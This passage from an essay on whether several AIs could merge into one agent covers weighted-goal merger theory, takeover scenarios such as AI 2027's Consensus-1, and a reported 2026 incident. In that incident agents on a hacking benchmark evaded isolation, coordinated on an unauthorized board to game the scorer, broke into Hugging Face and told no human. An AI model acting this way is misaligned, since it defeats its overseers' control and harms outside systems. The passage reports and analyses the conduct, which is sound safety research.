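Here $P_1(o)$ is the probability that player 1 gave to *o*, given the machine's earlier actions, and $E_1$ is the expected value according to player 1's beliefs. If both players gave *o* the same probability, the probability cancels out and leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. The robot could cut the cake in half, for a utility of 20 each, or give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the second policy, so both prefer it.

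A robot with fixed weights cannot do this. It would cut the cake in half unless one person had more than two thirds of the weight, in which case that person would get all of it whatever the color. A robot that follows Critch's rule starts with equal weights. When it sees that the color is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has nine times Bob's weight, so she gets the cake.

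This is a bet, and someone who thought red and green equally likely would expect each of them to get 15 from it, compared with 20 from sharing. The rule also solves Dai's problem with the safe in the same slightly alarming way. The machine judges A's guess by A's beliefs and B's guess by B's, so it tries both, and neither AI has that reason to refuse the merger.

Small differences in prediction can quickly shift the weights in a merged goal. Suppose A and B merge with equal weights, and A gave a probability of 60% to each thing the machine goes on to observe, while B gave it 50%. After ten observations, A's goal has 86% of the weight. After fifty, it outweighs B's by about 9,100 to 1. The merger began as a fair compromise, but the machine now works almost entirely for A, even though neither side broke the agreement. B agreed to these terms because it expected to be the better predictor. If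 B was the one that cared about people, the machine now gives their interests almost no weight.

Such a machine seems to pass the single-aim test, even though its priorities keep changing and someone who assumed fixed weights would predict it badly. Critch also proves that it acts like a single agent with an odd outlook, which is that either the world works as Alice believes and Alice's goal is the right one, or it works as Bob believes and Bob's goal is. For that agent, evidence about the world is also evidence about what to value. An observer who knew both sets of beliefs and the starting weights could use this description from beginning to end, without having to wait until the group had acted, as they would for the single AI's new weights after the fire.

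The result assumes the players know each other's beliefs and have already learned what they can from each other's disagreement. If Bob has seen something Alice hasn't, she would do better to ask him than bet against him. The players might also lie about their beliefs or their other options to get a better deal, and Critch leaves that problem to later work.

### Fairness after the merger

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, objects to weighted sums even when everyone has the same beliefs. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in strict proportion to how much they get. If the merged agent gives one of them more weight, that person gets all the cake. With equal weights, the agent is indifferent to who gets it, so the tiniest incentive could make it give everything to one of them. Alice and Bob might want a fair split, but a weighted sum adds up how well each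 is doing regardless of how the total is divided.

The independence axiom of standard decision theory implies that if an agent is indifferent between giving a cake to Alice and giving it to Bob, it must also be indifferent between either of those and flipping a coin to decide who gets it. People who care about fairness often strictly prefer the coin flip. The researcher Scott Garrabrant rejects the axiom because he thinks rational agents should be able to lock in values like fairness by prior agreement.

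One commenter replied that agents with such simple preferences wouldn't mind losing everything in some situations, as long as they gained enough in others. Suppose two AIs have 45 units each. Half of the 90 units will turn out to suit the first AI's goal and half the second's, and each unit is worth 2 to the goal it suits and 1 to the other. If the AIs split the units at random, each gets 22.5 suitable units and 22.5 others, worth 67.5 in total. If they build an AI that weights their goals equally, it uses every unit for the goal it suits, and each original AI gets 90. Critch's suggestion for a related problem might also help. The AIs could adjust their utility functions very slightly so that each extra unit counts for a little less, and the merged AI would then have a definite division to aim for.

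Another commenter pointed out that if a merger doesn't maximize some weighted sum of the parties' utilities, there is another merger that everyone would like at least as much. Ngo responded with the example of a marriage. The most consistent arrangement might be for one spouse to make every decision while taking the other's wishes into account. Few people would accept this, because nothing would ensure that the spouse in charge kept caring about the other's wishes. Instead, each spouse keeps some power and they accept some inconsistency, as democracies do.

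That is a good reason not to let A run the merged group, but a weaker reason not to use a new AI that A, B and C have built and checked together. The new AI would still need to know what they want, and each has a reason to exaggerate. A could claim that it would be very upset to get less than half the resources. It could even rewrite itself to make the claim true before anyone inspected it. Dai suggested working out each AI's original goals from records of its training. Ngo doubted that this would be easy, since an AI can put as much intelligence into hiding its goals as another can into discovering them.

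### Agreeing on a procedure instead

In Ngo's alternative, which he calls coalitional agency, the members agree on a way of making decisions. The simplest example is sharing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose. If A divides an asteroid belt into two parts and B picks one, A does best to make the parts equally valuable to itself. Each then gets at least half by its own standards, and neither has to report a utility function. The AIs could also use the method in situations they hadn't foreseen when they made the agreement, whereas a bargain over outcomes would have to cover every situation in advance.

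For larger problems, he suggests prediction markets to settle what the group believes, auctions for the right to carry out a plan, and votes on what the group should value. In one kind of vote, the group draws a ballot at random and follows it. With votes in proportion to power, A would decide 44% of the questions, B 39% and C 17%.

Such a group could have one decision-maker, in the sense that one procedure settles everything and everyone obeys it. But it would fail the single-aim test, at least with random ballots. Jørgensen and colleagues' simulated countries used the same method when a randomly chosen citizen made the decision, and that was when they were hardest to treat as agents. The group could also fail the outsider test. If the question were whether to seize humanity's 10 units, humanity could pay C 2 units to vote against, and C's ballot would decide one time in six.

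Ngo hopes one could treat the market's prices as the group's beliefs and the results of its votes as its goals. He describes the theory as vague and tentative, and he hasn't shown that a group run this way would behave predictably enough to count as an agent with a goal of its own. He does explain why AIs might not merge fully even if they could.

### Who would be left out of a merger

Agents can merge more easily when their goals are easy to state. Ngo compares this to companies, which can buy each other partly because they all roughly want to make money. Royal marriages could unite countries because they reduced each country's many interests to those of one family. He imagines a small council that decides how AI develops. A dictatorship could join in exchange for a seat for its dictator, but a democracy might be torn about giving that much power to its current leader.

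Dai worries that this will pressure everyone else, including humans and AIs that side with them, to simplify their goals before they understand what they really want, so that they can join the winning coalition. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, he describes a related problem, which is that an AI that lets people switch it off or change how it works couldn't merge with one that doesn't. If only C has an off switch, A and B can't include C without removing the switch or giving humanity control over the merged AI. They would more likely merge without C and have 75 units against 25 for C and humanity. A safety measure that works on one AI could therefore leave that AI, and the people the measure protects, on the losing side.

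### Two treaty AIs called Consensus-1

The authors of AI 2027 describe a merger in one of the scenario's two endings. The leading American and Chinese AIs both have goals that their makers never intended. They persuade their governments to replace them both with a new AI, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries and everyone else to flourish. It is in fact a compromise between the goals of the two AIs, with no rival left to oppose it, and it later kills nearly everyone. This is Dai's third AI almost exactly. (How much of a compromise it is remains unclear. The ending describes the result as Agent-4's idea of utopia and doesn't mention anything the Chinese AI wanted.)

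AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) reuses the name Consensus-1 for a quite different system. Three AIs agree to divide space, with one getting half and the other two a quarter each. One of the quarters serves the United States and its allies. The AIs design Consensus-1 to enforce the deal, and it acts as an impartial arbiter while each AI pursues its own goals in its own share.

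Both versions put one AI above all the others, so either could make the world a singleton in Bostrom's sense, but only the first gives that world one aim. Earlier in the second scenario, two of the AIs form something "akin to a 'corporate merger'", with copies of both working throughout a Chinese company. But each keeps its own goals and would betray the other if it could seize power alone, so they haven't merged by Dai's definition.

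### One decision-maker, and sometimes one aim

These stories show why an observer who hears that several AIs have merged should ask what the AIs built, though they don't show which kind of merger is likely.

| What the AIs have | One decision-maker? | One stable objective? |
|---|---|---|
| The same selfish goal in each copy | No | No |
| The same goal for the world | No, but bribes don't split them | Yes, apart from errors of information and coordination |
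| A new AI with fixed weights on their goals | Yes | Yes |
| A coin flip, then a new AI with the winner's goal | Yes, after the flip | Yes, after the flip |
| A new AI that follows Critch's rule | Yes | Only for an observer who knows the members' beliefs |
| A shared procedure of votes, markets or auctions | Yes, if everyone obeys it | Usually not |
| A treaty AI that enforces a division | Yes, on what the treaty covers | No |

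Humanity would have the least influence over a world in which AIs had merged into one system with fixed weights on their several goals. People couldn't bargain with any of the original AIs, because those AIs would no longer exist, and the merged AI would refuse any offer that did less for its combined goal than taking what it wanted. Anything it did for people would have to come from what the original AIs wanted before they merged.

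## A real case: were the agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident one agent?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents acted together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were among tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI was running on hacking tasks and meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 agents, including these 700, found a way to communicate and posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that nobody had authorized.

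*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The three had far too much material to read themselves, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. They warn that the model may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

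### What the agents shared

About 95% of the agents were copies of one research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had a task from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a test program through one specified weakness. Most agents had different programs to attack, but some had the same one. An estimated 30% to 40% of the benchmark's programs can't be broken in the specified way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for a general way to get the automated scorer to pass them anyway.

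They also shared a mistake. They thought the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, when OpenAI had no such check in place, so hundreds of agents spent days on an obstacle that didn't exist. (A single agent with the same false belief would have wasted its time too, so the mistake is no evidence either way.)

The agents did not strictly share a goal, because "pass my task" means something different for each agent, just as "I should control as much as possible" does for two selfish copies. But one agent passing took nothing away from the others, so even completely selfish agents could share what they learned without losing anything.

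Some agents ran experiments that could reveal something useful about the scorer but might end their own runs. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding and only a few explicit trades, and the agents often wrote in their reasoning about helping "peers" or the "collective".

How much this reveals about their goals depends on what the volunteers had to lose. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing, and its experiment would ruin that chance but raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. An agent that wants as many passes as possible for the group should volunteer, since the group would lose 0.05 expected passes and gain 3, while an agent that wants only its own pass should refuse. But if its chance is already zero, it loses nothing by volunteering, whichever goal it has. Agents who recruited volunteers looked for those with little of their computing budget left, and many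 volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances, so most of them probably gave up little.

Agents with more to lose hesitated. One promised to run an experiment, reasoning "We should obey collective", and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that the result could save hundreds, and it seems to have gone ahead. A third agent, which had invented one of these kinds of experiment, canceled its own attempt minutes before finishing because it thought that the group would learn little and that the risk to its own task might be more than 20%. It may have been right about how little the group would learn, but it clearly still cared about its own task.

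### Who assigned the work

An agent called PHASEONE10841 started the main board by asking for help with its impossible task. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived and called itself PHASEONE[big]. (The brackets replace a part of the name that OpenAI redacted.) The first agent sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and PHASEONE[big] then organized hundreds of agents into several lines of research.

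PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments, which Wijk and colleagues estimate were about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on July 9 and had fallen to about 5% by July 11. The agents that received these assignments often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%, but PHASEONE[big] almost certainly wasn't directing every agent.

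PHASEONE[big] wasn't the main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face either. Other agents took that role, and agents often specialized in one part of the work. PHASEONE[big] assigned some tasks in the hope of finding a connection to the ExploitGym test programs, and seems to have lost interest when no agent found one.

Most agents apparently joined the attack without an order. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. The researchers didn't have time to check the results carefully.

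| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts, in private data | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

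Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. Someone who modeled the board as a single attacker would have predicted this well. But the high turnout is weaker evidence of unity than it looks, because the agents were mostly copies of one model, had similar problems and had just read the same news. Many of them could have reached the same decision without considering the group.

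### How the group made decisions

The agents invented rules for avoiding collisions. An agent could "own" a shared resource, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to replace it, because only the owner was supposed to write there. The teammate looked up what the team had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, heard no veto, and replaced the file. The owner later came back and thanked it.

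At other times the rules gave very little protection. One agent announced a riskier plan and left about 40 seconds for objections. Nobody replied, so it went ahead. Another agent found that someone had overwritten its work despite its request to hold off, and suspected the culprit was reckless or malicious. Agents also posted under each other's names, at least once by accident. On July 13 some agents began signing messages cryptographically, and by the end of that day 19 agents had posted keys and sent 429 signed messages.

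Open disagreement sometimes changed what the group did. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first dropped the idea. Outright refusal was rare. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognized the activity against Hugging Face as malicious and stayed out. Another limited what it would do but continued to take part.

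*The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) calls the social order that the agents built on the message board "the Board." Its rules and projects outlasted the agents that started them, and later agents treated them as reasons to act. When one agent obtained access to another service, it noted that the board had not prohibited using it, as if the board were an authority and anything it had not prohibited was allowed.

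Grinbaum nonetheless places the Board between a statistical aggregate and a corporate agent. Its membership changed, it had no "unified procedure for forming decisions", and PHASEONE[big] was a major coordinator but did not have final authority. The veto cases support this, because a plan went ahead if nobody who happened to be reading objected in time, so the same proposal could pass at noon and fail an hour later. Through its assignments and vetoes, the Board partly met List and Pettit's conditions for group agency, but it had no settled way to reconcile the results.

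The title refers to an ancient Jewish story in which 200 angels plan a forbidden descent to Earth. Their leader fears that the others will back out and leave him to be punished alone, so they all swear an oath on Mount Hermon. In the terms used for A, B and C, he has a commitment problem and the oath is meant to make the agreement binding. Grinbaum found no such founding pact among the agents and expects people to tell the agents' story as though there had been one. News reports soon described a "swarm" and a "hive mind". But an agent could leave the board at any time, and only its own reasons for staying and some pressure from its peers kept it there.

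### One agent or eighteen?

The count of 1,200 agents treats every run of a model as a separate agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) shows why this isn't obviously right, using an example in which someone asks an AI to improve a home internet connection. The AI makes 17 copies of itself, which consult several other AIs. Months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network without permission. The original AI and its copies could count as one agent, because they started out identical, or as 18, because each has its own task and memory.

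Arbel and colleagues say the answer depends on why one is counting. For some legal purposes, it is enough to establish what they call thin identity, which connects each action to a responsible human. Thick identity means sorting AIs into persistent units with stable, coherent goals. They want this because the law could then penalize an AI by interfering with its goals, and a penalty aimed at the wrong unit wouldn't deter anyone.

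Thin identity is fairly easy to establish in the Hugging Face case, since OpenAI ran all the agents. Thick identity is much harder, because there are at least four candidates:

- Each run could be an agent, with the goal of passing its own task.
- Runs with the same task could form one agent. PHASEONE10841 handed its work to PHASEONE[big] much as a person might leave notes for the next morning.
- The whole board could be an agent whose goal is to defeat the scorer.
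- The research model could be the agent, with all its copies as parts.

An earlier event separates the last two. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on June 27 to activity that staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. On July 6 OpenAI moved to a fresh system, which wiped the board's messages. By July 8 agents in the new runs were communicating again, and the agent that founded the main July board didn't know that others had set up a board about five hours earlier. If the board was the agent, OpenAI had destroyed one agent and then faced another, whereas if the model was the agent, the same agent had lost its notes and started again. Someone trying to prevent a third board would do better to focus on the model, because whatever made its copies look for each other had survived the wipe.

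For deterrence, counting each run as a separate agent seems more useful. A threat to fail one agent's task would matter to that agent as long as it still expected to pass, but it wouldn't necessarily matter to the others. It also wouldn't do much to deter an agent that already expected to fail.

Arbel and colleagues propose to make thick identity easier by letting AIs run a new kind of company that owns money and computing power. The AIs in charge would have a strong incentive to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, and companies that chose badly would tend to run out of resources. The agents on the board faced almost none of this pressure. Any agent that found the board could post, and agents gave away discoveries without checking who would use them. The signed messages were perhaps a first step toward checking, but they appeared only on the last day that Wijk and colleagues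 studied.

### Measuring what the group added

Language models influence one another in groups. Grinbaum cites experiments in which they developed shared conventions that no one had imposed, and in which a model's judgment shifted with the size of a majority or with how competent the other models seemed. But influence alone isn't enough to make a group one agent. Shoppers influence each other when they copy what is in fashion, and nobody would call them one agent.

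A better measure would compare the group with the same agents kept apart. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. This is nearly certain for some of the agents' experiments, because an agent that ended its own run needed another agent to receive the result. Wijk and colleagues also say it would take more experiments to judge how hard the other milestones were. The group never found the general method it was looking for, so it is unclear how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

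An accidental intervention occurred at about 01:30 on July 12, when a large fraction of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that the analysis had ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. The drop could have come from losing the coordinators, from losing many ordinary members at the same moment, or from the attack having produced little that helped with the scorer. Separating these explanations would require removing only the coordinators and seeing whether other agents took their place.

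### The three tests

Nobody applied the outsider test to the group by making an offer or threat to some of its members. OpenAI could, for example, have promised a pass to the first agent that reported the board, which would have appealed to an agent with an impossible task.

The closest thing to evidence is that, as far as the transcripts show, no agent alerted a human, and only three to six considered it. Drexler thought collusion was especially fragile when one defector could ruin it, yet none of the roughly 1,200 agents defected. Their silence resembles that of a single agent, but it reveals little about what they would have done if someone had offered them a reward for reporting. The few that considered reporting weren't turning down a reward out of loyalty. They gave reasons such as that it wasn't their task or that they saw no way to do it. One agent's objection was also enough to stop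 the vetoed email, so an outsider who could influence the right agent might have stopped other plans.

The group did better on the conflict-cost test. Its members didn't arm against each other, and they shared most of what they found, though one agent considered keeping a method to itself until it had read the data it wanted, partly to avoid attracting a crowd. Other losses came from duplicated work, ignored requests to hold off, false alarms and mistaken identities. Few of these came from rivalry. Most look like the result of slow and unreliable messages, which would to some extent also affect a single AI spread over as many machines.

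On the single-aim test, the goal "find a way past the scorer" predicts a good deal of what the agents did. It explains why hundreds of them switched to Hugging Face when that looked promising, and why PHASEONE[big] lost interest when it found no connection to its task. The goal predicts behavior less well when the group's interest conflicts with a member's own. In those cases, some agents gave up their runs, some bargained for time, and at least one put its own task first.

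So the group was a fairly loose coalition. It may still have been a de facto singleton for a defender at Hugging Face on the afternoon of July 11, because treating it as one attacker who could do hundreds of things at once would have led to much the same defense. But OpenAI could have made a mistake by treating the group this way if it had assumed that no agent could be persuaded to report the others.

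### Copies with nothing to divide

A, B and C have different goals and want the same resources. The agents on the board were mostly copies of one model, and one agent passing didn't make it harder for the others to pass. If the scorer had passed only the first ten of the 1,200, an agent that posted a working method would have risked letting its rivals beat it. The transcripts don't show whether the agents would still have shared methods under that rule.

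Training may also have made the agents ready to cooperate. OpenAI says it means to keep agents isolated in most training and evaluation, but for some samples it turns on features that let a model delegate work to other agents. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that such training could explain why the agents accepted assignments from strangers. AIs from competing companies might not have learned to cooperate with each other this way.

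Even so, the incident makes it more plausible that A, B and C could organize themselves. Nobody designed the board, appointed its coordinators or told the agents to form a group, yet more than 50 agents were using it within hours of the first message. If AIs with compatible aims can organize this quickly, the harder question is whether A, B and C would stay organized once they had something to fight over.
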